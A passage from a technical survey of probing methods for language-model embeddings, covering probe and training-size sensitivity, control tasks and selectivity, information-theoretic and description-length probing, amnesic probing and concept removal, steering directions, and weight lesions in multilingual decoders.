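Researchers still use the transform in newer language models. *S2Sent* (2025) builds it into a trained sentence encoder in place of averaging, because an average keeps only the lowest frequency. *FreqKV* (2025) uses it to compress the vectors that a language model stores for earlier tokens, and reports that most of the signal in text is in the low frequencies. In fastText vectors, Almarwani and colleagues found no steady decline from low to high frequencies, and only coefficient 0 tended to be larger than the rest. Attention may explain the difference,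 because it can make the vectors of neighbouring tokens more alike, while fixed vectors change abruptly from one word to the next. If so, a few coefficients should preserve more of a transformer's output than of a sequence of fixed word vectors. Almarwani and Diab used mBERT only to find translations, so their results don't show whether the transform would also improve mBERT's scores on the probing tasks.

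## How the classifier and its training data affect the result

Some of the scores so far depended on the probe as much as on the vectors. For example, rescaling an average seemed to add 40 points on word content, probably because the larger numbers made the probe easier to train. Researchers who probe the same vectors with different classifiers or amounts of training data may therefore rank the encoders differently. Eger and colleagues measured how much the rankings change.

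### Four classifiers and six training sizes

They compared seven English encoders:

- an average of word vectors
- the average, maximum and minimum of the same vectors, joined end to end
- a recurrent network with random weights
- InferSent
- QuickThought, which learns to recognise neighbouring sentences
- LASER
- BERT, with mean pooling of the last layer

Their nine tasks were length, word content, bigram shift, tree depth, top constituents, subject number, passive voice and two new ones. The new tasks were to detect a verb that disagrees with its subject, as in "They works together", and to predict the distance between subject and verb.

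For every task, they trained logistic regression, a small neural network (MLP), a random forest and naive Bayes. A random forest combines many decision trees, and naive Bayes treats each number in the vector as separate evidence. They trained each classifier on sets of 2,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 100,000 sentences, which gives 24 combinations of classifier and training size per task.

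To compare two settings, they correlated the seven encoders' scores in one with their scores in the other. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly. They counted a correlation as zero if its p-value was above 0.2. With seven encoders, this means everything below about 0.55 counts as zero.

Changing only the training size left the scores fairly similar. The average correlation between training sizes was between 0.81 and 0.85 for three of the classifiers and 0.67 for naive Bayes, though the least similar pair of sizes for the MLP correlated at only 0.42. Changing the classifier made a larger difference, as these average correlations show.

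| | Logistic regression | Random forest | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Logistic regression | | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Random forest | | | 0.32 |

Eger and colleagues then looked for the setting whose ranking of the encoders came closest to the consensus of all 24 settings. Logistic regression with 10,000 sentences did best, at 7.6 out of 9. Logistic regression with 20,000 (7.3) and the random forest with 100,000 (7.2) were close behind. Across the classifiers, 2,000 and 100,000 were the least stable training sizes, although 100,000 is the standard size in SentEval.

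The result for 100,000 partly follows from the design, because a size in the middle of the range is never far from the others, while the smallest and largest are far from most of them. If the range had gone up to a million sentences, 100,000 would probably have looked more stable. The consensus also favours logistic regression and the MLP, which make up half the settings and mostly agree with each other. Eger and colleagues warn against mistaking the stable region for a "region of truth".

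Differences in vector length may explain some of the changes in rank. The encoders produce between 300 and 4,096 numbers per sentence. With 2,000 training sentences, logistic regression has more weights than examples for three of the seven encoders, so a small training set may put those three at a disadvantage.

### Turkish, Russian and Georgian

Eger and colleagues used the most stable setting, logistic regression with about 10,000 sentences, to compare English with Turkish, Russian and Georgian. For most tasks, the encoders' scores in English had no clear correlation with their scores in the other languages. Bigram shift was the only task where scores correlated positively for every pair of languages. On subject-verb agreement, the correlation between English and Turkish was negative. Results in the other three languages agreed more with one another than with those in English.

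They contrast this with the agreement between Polish and English that Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska reported, and find their own result more plausible because a good encoder should store what matters in a particular language. But their comparison changes more than the language. They used 1,000 words for the word content task in English and only 30 in the other languages. For those languages, they also replaced English BERT with mBERT and trained InferSent on machine translations, which were noticeably worse for Georgian than for Turkish or Russian.

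Class balance may matter even more. The English sets for subject number and passive voice have equal classes, but in the Turkish sets the larger class is five times the size of the smaller one for subject number and six times for passive voice. In an appendix, Eger and colleagues report results for English sets with class ratios of 1:5 and 1:10. For these two tasks, the encoders' scores on the unequal sets typically did not correlate with their scores on the balanced ones. The Turkish results for both tasks could therefore differ from the English ones even if the encoders represented the two languages in the same way.

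Seven encoders are also too few to measure a correlation precisely. If the observed correlation is zero, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.75 to 0.75. If it is 0.8, the interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.97. The Polish study has the same weakness because it used only eight embeddings. Its test sets were better matched, so it is the fairer comparison of two languages, but neither study can establish whether English rankings hold in other languages. Testing this would take several dozen multilingual encoders, each with the same weights in every language, on matched test sets.

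The choice of encoders can reverse a result even within English. Conneau and colleagues tested more than 40 embeddings and found that accuracy at predicting sentence length correlated negatively with performance on most practical tasks. Eger and colleagues used seven encoders and three practical tasks, and found that the correlations for sentence length were positive in English and negative in Georgian. Subject-verb agreement was their best predictor of practical performance across the four languages, correlating positively in seven of the twelve combinations of language and task.

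### Control tasks and selectivity

In a review by Graichen and colleagues, 85% of the 147 studies that probed transformers reported recovering syntactic information. Publication bias may explain some of this high rate, but a probe can also succeed because its classifier learns the task during training.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this ability. For part-of-speech labelling, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and used the same label wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always count as a preposition and "ran" always as an adjective. These labels have no linguistic basis, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

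In an invented example, a linear probe labels 95% of words correctly with the real labels and 65% with the random ones, so its selectivity is 30 points. An MLP on the same vectors scores 96% and 91%, for a selectivity of 5 points. The MLP is much better at memorising arbitrary labels, so its extra point of accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about the vectors.

The actual results looked much like this. The table gives percentages for English word vectors from the first recurrent layer of ELMo.

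| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Shrinking the MLP from 1,000 hidden units to ten made it far less able to memorise but barely reduced its accuracy on the real task. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for parts of speech. Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe by switching off random units during training, did not reliably help. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on, the MLP scored 92.3% and the simpler probe 89.0%, although the MLP's selectivity was slightly below zero. Hewitt and Liang accept that an MLP may be the better choice there, because a simpler probe may miss some information about the tree.

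Selectivity can also reverse a comparison of layers. With a linear probe, ELMo's first recurrent layer had higher part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 vs. 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy comes from word identity, which is easier to extract from that layer and helps the probe predict both part-of-speech and control labels.

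This explanation also exposes a weakness of selectivity, because accuracy on random labels depends on how clearly the vectors identify each word as well as on the probe's ability to memorise. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that probes a language model through prompts reached 74.5% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels, so it would have been the worst of the probes tested if judged by selectivity. However, another test in the same paper suggested that it was the least able to learn a task by itself.

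*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applied the method to part-of-speech labels. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the vectors encode a property, but high selectivity alone does not show that the model's layers have learned that property. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word vectors had a selectivity of 20.6.

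Pooling can affect selectivity too. *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing* (2021) ran control tasks on each layer of mBERT in several languages. Summing the vectors of a word's pieces gave about the same scores on the real task as averaging them, but higher selectivity.

### Controls for whole sentences

A control task assigns random labels to items that must occur in both the training and the test set. Words do, and so do some pairs of words, and *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) assigned random labels to such pairs. Whole sentences rarely repeat, so if each one has its own random label, nothing a probe memorises in training helps it label the test sentences, and it scores at chance.

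Selectivity then reduces to accuracy minus chance. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) used a control of this general kind, shuffling all the labels and averaging over ten shuffles. For some tasks, it reported the share of the control's errors that the real probe avoids:

1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task)

If the control scores exactly at chance, this is the fraction of the gap between chance and a perfect score that the probe has closed. It doesn't show what the probe relied on.

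A more informative control would attach the random labels to a feature that many sentences share. In a tense task, for instance, each main-verb form could have one random label, "past" or "present", in every sentence where it is the main verb. To predict the label, a probe would have to identify the main verb from the sentence embedding and learn which label goes with it. This control wouldn't work on the original English data, because the training and test sets share no main-verb forms.

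*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers a model for vectors that never repeat. Its probes predict whether transplanting an internal vector from a language model's written reasoning will succeed, which depends partly on how early in the reasoning the vector comes from. The paper used two controls:

- All vectors from the same position share one random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the position.
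- The real labels change places at random among vectors from the same position, so position remains a clue but nothing else does.

In the second control, all 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis did better on the real labels, by an average AUROC of 0.26 to 0.28, so they must have used more than position.

For sentence embeddings, length could take the place of position. To control a tree-depth task, a researcher would shuffle the depth labels among sentences with the same number of words. Longer sentences would still tend to have higher depth labels, but a sentence's label would no longer depend on its structure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that chance is 18% and a probe scores 45% when trained on the real labels and 25% when trained on the shuffled ones. Length alone would then account for 7 of the 27 points above chance, and the other 20 would need another explanation.

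### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a probe should be weak. They start from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

Y is the label and R is the vector. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, measured in bits, and H(Y | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the vector is known. For two equally common tenses, H(Y) is 1 bit. If the vector leaves 0.3 bits of uncertainty, it contains 0.7 bits of information about tense.

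A probe's average loss on new sentences can't fall below H(Y | R), except by chance in a finite sample. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information the vectors contain about the property, and the probe with the most accurate probabilities gives the closest estimate. On this view, researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex. Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between a probe learning the task and the vectors encoding the property.

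They also object to the design of control tasks. A lookup table can do as well as possible on the part-of-speech control task by returning the label each word had in training and guessing the most common label for new words. Selectivity therefore favours probes that memorise badly, although learning a language includes memorising thousands of words.

Their more troubling argument uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem which says that processing data can't add information about anything outside it. An encoder computes its vectors from the sentence, so

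I(Y; vectors) ≤ I(Y; sentence)

If no two sentences produce the same vectors, the vectors identify the sentence and so contain exactly as much information about syntax as the text itself. A perfect probe would then measure a property of the language, such as how far a sentence determines its words' parts of speech, and nothing about the encoder.

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different sentences produce different vectors. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that for decoders with random starting weights and ordinary training, the probability that two different inputs have the same last-token vector is zero. The proof doesn't cover encoders such as mBERT, or rounding to low numerical precision, but in billions of comparisons across six real models, no two inputs had the same vector.

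Pimentel and colleagues also estimated these quantities for mBERT in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes and kept the one that did best on validation data. The table shows how many bits of uncertainty remained with the vectors for five of the languages. Without the vectors, the uncertainty was 3.0 to 3.6 bits for parts of speech and 3.8 to 4.5 bits for grammatical relations.

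| Language | Parts of speech, mBERT | Parts of speech, fastText | Relations, mBERT | Relations, fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Finnish | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| Tamil | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.17 | 1.23 |

mBERT beat fixed word vectors on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages. It beat them on relations in all eleven, but the gain was at most about 12% of the original uncertainty.

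According to the theory, mBERT cannot do worse in this comparison, because its vectors should identify both the word and its context. It did worse in Finnish, Turkish and Tamil because even the best of 50 probes, trained on limited data, could not extract all the information in the vectors. Pimentel and colleagues also averaged the vectors for the pieces of each word, which may have diluted information about grammatical endings in languages like Finnish. They conclude that probing research needs a proper measure of how easy information is to extract, but do not propose one.

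### What depth can add to a pooled vector

The data-processing inequality has a direct consequence for probing curves. Let Tₗ be the full ordered list of token vectors at layer l. Each layer computes its list from the previous one, so

I(Y; T₀) ≥ I(Y; T₁) ≥ I(Y; T₂) ≥ …

When the probe receives the full list of token vectors from each layer, information about a label can only stay the same or fall from one layer to the next. Any rise in accuracy across layers would therefore have to come from the probe.

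Sentence probes take only the pooled vector pₗ as input, and its information about Y has no such limit from layer to layer. Pooling can't add information, so I(Y; pₗ) ≤ I(Y; Tₗ). But the model computes pₗ₊₁ from all the token vectors at layer l, not from pₗ, so I(Y; pₗ₊₁) can be greater than I(Y; pₗ).

First-token pooling is the clearest case, because the start marker contains no information about the sentence at layer 0 but can gain it from the other tokens in higher layers.

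The same can happen with the mean. Suppose a toy model represents "dog" as 1, "bites" as 0 and "man" as 2, and its one layer adds to each token's value the average of that value and the values of all earlier tokens.

| Sentence | Tokens before | Mean before | Tokens after | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog bites man | 1, 0, 2 | 1 | 2, 0.5, 3 | 1.83 |
| man bites dog | 2, 0, 1 | 1 | 4, 1, 2 | 2.33 |

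The two sentences' means are identical before the layer, so no probe could use them to identify which animal did the biting, but they differ after it. The ordered list of tokens already distinguished the sentences, and the layer only changed the token vectors so that their mean does too.

A rising curve can therefore mean that the pooled vector has gained information, even though the model as a whole has not. But this can't explain every rise. In the GPT-2 and Gemma 3 models that Nikolaou and colleagues tested layer by layer, different texts had different last-token vectors at every layer tested. Each of those vectors in principle identified the whole text, and so contained all the information about its properties. If a probe does better on the last token at layer 15 than at layer 5 of such a model, the information has become easier to extract.

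A text that is recoverable in principle can still be hard to compute. Nikolaou and colleagues can efficiently rebuild a text from all its token vectors at one layer, but they leave an efficient method that uses only the last vector to future research. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also treats computing the text as the hard part, even with a full set of vectors.

### Usable information

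Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a definition that takes this work into account. An encrypted message contains as much mutual information about its subject as the original, but without the key, a reader can use almost none of it. Their measure therefore depends on the set V of predictors that the reader may use, such as all logistic regressions:

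I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

H_V(Y | R) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve when predicting Y with the vector R, and H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss without the vector. If V contains every possible function, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R) is ordinary mutual information. If V is a smaller set, processing the vector can increase the information that predictors in V can use, just as decrypting a message does.

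Subject-verb agreement gives a simple example. Suppose a vector has two numbers. The first is 1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, and the second does the same for the verb. The subject and verb agree if the numbers match. If all four combinations are equally common, a logistic regression can't do better than guessing, because no straight line separates (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the usable information is 0 bits. If the next layer multiplies the two numbers, the product is 1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement, so the usable information rises to 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit in both layers.

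A probe's score measures how much information about a property one kind of classifier can use. The encoder's computations can increase that amount, which answers the objection that probing can't reveal anything about an encoder. Because the score depends on the classifier, "Does layer 8 encode agreement?" has no single answer unless the question also specifies a classifier, as in "How well can a logistic regression predict agreement from the mean of layer 8?"

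Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, used this idea to separate what a layer adds from what the words already provide. They trained one probe on the model's layer-0 vector and another on that vector joined to a later layer's, then subtracted the first probe's score from the second's. This way, the later layer isn't penalized for dropping information that was already in the words.

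In the English encoder RoBERTa, part-of-speech information seemed to decline in the upper layers. When the classifier also received the layer-0 vector, the information added by context remained available much deeper into the model. Only information that the word alone could supply had declined. Including layer 0 did not change the pattern for sentiment, the only task that used mean-pooled sentences.

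For ELMo's two recurrent layers, the usual comparison with layer 0 showed gains on parts of speech of 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing showed gains of 0.22 and 0.20. The smaller gap supports the selectivity finding that word identity had exaggerated the difference between the layers, but the first layer still led slightly, so the results don't support the reversed ranking based on selectivity.

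The same test would work for sentence embeddings. Concatenating a bag of vectors with each layer's pooled vector would show what the layer adds on tasks such as tense, where a probe already scores highly from the words alone.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the vectors, but only the sender has the labels and must transmit them in as few bits as possible. If the labels are easy to predict from the vectors, the sender needs few bits.

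The simpler of their two methods, the online code, works as follows:

1. Send the first small block of labels without a model, at log₂K bits per label for K classes.
2. Train a probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Use its predictions to send the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂p bits.
4. Train a new probe on everything sent so far, and repeat until all the labels have arrived.

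Suppose there are 1,000 tense labels in blocks of 100, 300 and 600 (the numbers are invented). The first block takes 100 bits to encode. With encoder A, the labels take 0.5 bits each in the second block and 0.4 in the third, so the total is 100 + 150 + 240 = 490 bits. With encoder B, they take 0.9 and 0.6 bits, for a total of 730. Probes trained on all 1,000 labels might be equally accurate for both encoders, but probes can learn tense from A with fewer examples.

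The other method, the variational code, adds the cost of describing the probe's weights to the cost of the labels. It gave similar results.

Voita and Titov applied both methods to the part-of-speech control task with a larger MLP. The table shows accuracy in per cent and the length of the online code in thousands of bits. Encoding the labels without a model would take about five million bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Code, real labels | Code, random labels |
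|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, so selectivity was negative. The code for the real labels was still much shorter, because they follow a pattern that a probe can learn from fewer examples. Across ten MLP probes of different sizes and depths, accuracy at layer 0 was higher for the real labels in only two cases, while the code was shorter for them in all ten. Layer 1 also ranked ahead of layer 2 by code length with every random seed tested, but layer 2 sometimes ranked ahead by accuracy.

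The measure also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly. When the task was to name the type of a phrase, ELMo's first layer scored 86.4% and a version with random upper layers scored 77.6%, but the random version needed almost twice as many bits. All these tests used English words and phrases, so it is unclear how large the gap would be for pooled sentence vectors.

The online code partly solves the problem that Eger and colleagues found with training size, because it combines results from many training sizes. Its length still depends on the type of probe and how the probe learns. Hewitt and colleagues point out that researchers have to choose a family of probes even when they measure description length. Rescaling the vectors can speed up a network's training, so it could shorten the code without adding information.

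### What syntactic probes get wrong

A probe's training sentences also determine which patterns it learns. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues examined this in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) using Hewitt and Manning's (2019) structural probe. The probe learns a linear transformation of the word vectors that makes the squared distance between two words match the number of links between them in the dependency tree. The researchers recover a tree by connecting all the words using the shortest total distance.

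Researchers trained a probe on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, using about 12,000 English sentences from the web. They tested a variant, the polar probe, which predicts the direction and type of each link. They also used 80,000 artificial sentences that varied one difficulty at a time.

Accuracy fell as the distance between two linked words grew, and it was lower for links deeper in the tree. In simple sentences with adverbs between subject and verb, such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly. The probability the model assigned to a word made little difference.

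A second noun next to the verb caused errors even in short sentences. In "The mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe often linked "moves" to "cat". It did worse when both nouns had the same number than when only the subject matched the verb, which suggests that it partly relied on matching forms. Ungrammatical verb forms led to even more errors. Overall, both probes recovered trees far better than the untransformed vectors did, but this advantage disappeared for the deepest links in ordinary text.

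An average score on ordinary text hides these failures, because most links in English join words that are close together. A sentence probe could have the same weakness. If nearly all its training sentences have the subject just before the verb, it can score well on subject number without learning to handle sentences where another noun comes between them.

Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several possible causes. The training data contain mostly links between neighbouring words, the models may encode syntax in a curved form that a linear probe distorts, or the models may not represent the structure correctly. Training the same probe on sentences with many long links would help separate the first explanation from the other two.

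## Tests that remove or change the encoded information

A probe can read a property from a vector even if that property doesn't affect anything the model does. For example, an untrained recurrent network encodes sentence length well, although it has never learned to use length. To test whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the training data, the vectors or the weights and measure the effect.

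### Training an encoder that has no use for the property

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained encoders on English inference data in which one property never varied. For tense, they kept only the 69,652 sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past, so tense could not help the encoder decide whether one sentence followed from the other. They built similar training sets for number, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on size-matched random samples of the full data.

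They then ran three of Conneau and colleagues' probing tasks. The table shows accuracy in per cent for a recurrent encoder with mean pooling, where chance accuracy is 50%.

| Task | Pretrained word vectors, property varies | Pretrained word vectors, property constant | Random word vectors, property varies | Random word vectors, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
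| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding the property constant hardly changed the scores. With pretrained word vectors, the largest loss across the four encoders and three tasks was 2.6 points. Starting from random word vectors lowered the scores far more, so most of the readable information came from the word vectors rather than from training on inference.

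The training sets were probably not perfectly uniform, because the rules used to select the sentences matched the standard probing labels only 88% to 89% of the time. A second experiment avoids this problem by using artificial strings of a's and b's. The encoder's task was to classify whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" at a random position in half the strings, which did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance. Encoders with smaller vectors did equally well on the main task but kept less information about the "c". It seems that a large vector has room for irrelevant information that training does not necessarily remove.

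### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, left the training alone and removed the property from the finished vectors of English BERT. Their method has six steps:

1. Train a linear probe for the property, such as part of speech.
2. Remove the directions that the probe relies on from every vector.
3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors and remove its directions too. Repeat until a new probe does at most one point better than always choosing the commonest class.
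4. Pass the changed vectors to BERT's output layer and measure how often it still predicts the right word.
5. Remove the same number of random directions from the original vectors and compare the damage.
6. Add the correct label back to the changed vectors, retrain the output layer and check whether accuracy recovers.

For a direction w of length one, the second step replaces each vector h with

h′ = h − (w·h)w

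If h is (1, 2) and w is (0.6, 0.8), then w·h is 2.2 and h′ is (−0.32, 0.24). Since w·h′ is 0, the old probe can no longer use h′.

The table shows the results for the last layer when the input included the word BERT had to predict. With no information removed, BERT predicted the word correctly about 94% of the time. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
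|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that a probe can detect but the model does not use at this point. A probe found them with 83% to 85% accuracy, yet removing them did not hurt word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Removing parts of speech, by contrast, hurt word prediction much more than removing random directions did.

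The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, with little information of any kind, and removing random directions was almost as harmful. Adding the labels back raised accuracy only to 73.8%, which suggests that the procedure had also removed other useful information.

In a second set of tests, BERT had to predict hidden words from their context, as it did in training. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 54.6%. The drop was concentrated in function words such as conjunctions, where accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3%. In one case BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and". Accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%.

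Elazar and colleagues also removed part-of-speech information from one layer at a time and let the remaining layers run as usual. When words were masked, removal did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, but a probe could identify parts of speech accurately only towards the last layers. The layer where a probe is most accurate is therefore not necessarily the layer where the information matters most.

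Later layers could sometimes restore the information that the projection removed. When BERT's input words were unmasked, removing part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers lowered probe accuracy in later layers by only 6 to 13 points. The projection removes only what a linear probe can detect, so a later layer can convert information that remains in non-linear form back into linear form.

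### What else the projection removes

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that amnesic probing can wrongly indicate that a model uses a property. A probe relies on any feature that helps separate the classes, including those that merely correlate with the property. They prove that a probe can rely on correlated features even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy, because a correlated feature can widen the gap between the classes.

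For example, suppose that in the toy vector (1, 2), the first number encodes what the model needs for its task and the second encodes the property. A probe that isolated the property would use the direction (0, 1), but because the two numbers are correlated, the trained probe uses (0.6, 0.8). Removing that direction changes the first number from 1 to −0.32. This change of sign may alter the model's answer, even though the model never used the second number.

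Kumar and colleagues tested this with classifiers trained on data in which the removed property could not help with the task. In one experiment, the classifier detected contradictions, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "never". The training examples either all contained negation words or all lacked them, so removing negation should have had no effect. But repeated projections reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for removal. In two similar experiments on tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

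Comparing with random directions doesn't answer this objection, because random directions are unlikely to remove the correlated feature. Adding the label back is a better check. If the model needed only the removed property, its accuracy should recover. If the projection also removed some other feature the model needed, the label can replace that feature only to the extent that it correlates with it.

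A more precise method of removal reduces the damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compares the original method, which removed hundreds of directions, with two alternatives that removed only one per class. Mean projection removes the direction between the average vector of a class and the average of all the others. LEACE makes the smallest change to the vectors that leaves a linear classifier no better than one that ignores them. The table shows the percentage of visible words that BERT predicted correctly, with the result for random directions after the slash.

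| Property removed | Original method | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

In this rerun of the original method, removing random directions did more harm than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties. With the newer methods, targeted removal always did more harm, so BERT does seem to use this information. But the effects were much smaller. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered performance by only 4 to 7 points, compared with 32 in the original study.

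These methods still can't separate a property from everything correlated with it. If nouns tend to come later in sentences than pronouns, for example, the difference between their average vectors will include some information about position.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, partly answer Kumar and colleagues. They argue that the worst problems affect methods that remove a property, and recommend switching its value instead, for example from singular to plural. Their tests used English sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", in which BERT had to predict "locks" or "lock". They changed the encoded number of the subject ("boy"), then used separately trained probes to check whether it had changed as intended and whether the number of the noun before the verb ("keys") had stayed the same.

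Suppose that after a switch to plural, the probe gives the subject a 0.9 probability of being plural. Completeness is then 0.9. If the probability that the other noun is plural falls from 0.8 to 0.6, it has moved by 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, so the second score, which the paper calls selectivity, is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. This is unrelated to the selectivity measured with control tasks. The overall reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, here 0.82.

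No method was reliable in every layer, but switching was more reliable than removal in each layer. The more reliable methods also changed BERT's predictions more. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to two decoders, Llama-3-8B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. It also introduces a switching method that scores higher than earlier ones on most of the paper's tests.

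The second score covers only properties that have a probe. If only two properties have probes, an intervention can score well on both measures and still damage a third property.

### Directions that read and directions that steer

Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the direction that best detects a concept is also the best one for changing a model's output. They steered each model by adding a direction to its internal vectors while it ran. They used the same two concepts (truthfulness and sentiment) and the same three decoders (8 to 12 billion parameters) as in their comparison of pooling rules.

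A small example shows why the two directions can differ. Suppose a vector has two numbers, and only the first depends on the concept, with an average that differs by 1 between the two classes. Both numbers contain noise with a variance of 1, and the correlation between their noise is 0.8. The difference between the class averages is (1, 0), but the best linear probe uses (1, −0.8), because subtracting part of the second number cancels some of the noise in the first. If the noise is normally distributed, this raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88. The −0.8 doesn't help with steering, because it changes a number that doesn't depend on the concept.

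Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions between these two extremes:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the class averages, Σ describes how the vectors vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that corrects for noise, and a large λ gives one close to Δμ. For a fair comparison, they set the strength of each direction so that all changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

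In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to Δμ than the best direction for reading was. This also held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The best reading directions had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for Δμ. For truthfulness, the best reading direction had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of Δμ, but for sentiment it steered about as well as Δμ.

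The comparison covers directions calculated by this formula, not trained logistic regression probes, and it includes no grammatical properties. It still suggests that a model may use a property even when pushing a vector along the probe's direction has little effect on the output, because the output may depend on a different direction.

The toy example also suggests why amnesic probing needed so many rounds. Removing the probe's direction, (1, −0.8), leaves the class averages 0.62 apart, so a new probe can still partly separate the classes. Removing (1, 0) leaves only the second number, which has the same average in both classes, so a linear probe can't use it to tell them apart. Mean projection removes directions like (1, 0), which run between the class averages.

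### Disabling weights in multilingual decoders

The earlier experiments in this section used English. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, from April 2026, covers English, French and Chinese. It disables weights in six decoders from the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, mainly to test how well the models then predict brain activity in people listening to a story.

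To choose the weights, the researchers trained each model further on novels in each language and gave every weight an importance score:

importance = |weight| × sum of |gradient| over the training steps

The gradient measures how much a small change in the weight would affect the model's error. They added each weight's scores for the three languages and set the 1% of weights with the highest totals to zero in each component of each layer.

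They then probed mean-pooled vectors from the last layer for sentence length, tree depth, top constituents and coordination inversion. Accuracy fell on all four tasks in all three languages, and fell most on top constituents and coordination inversion. The paper shows the drops in a chart but gives no exact figures.

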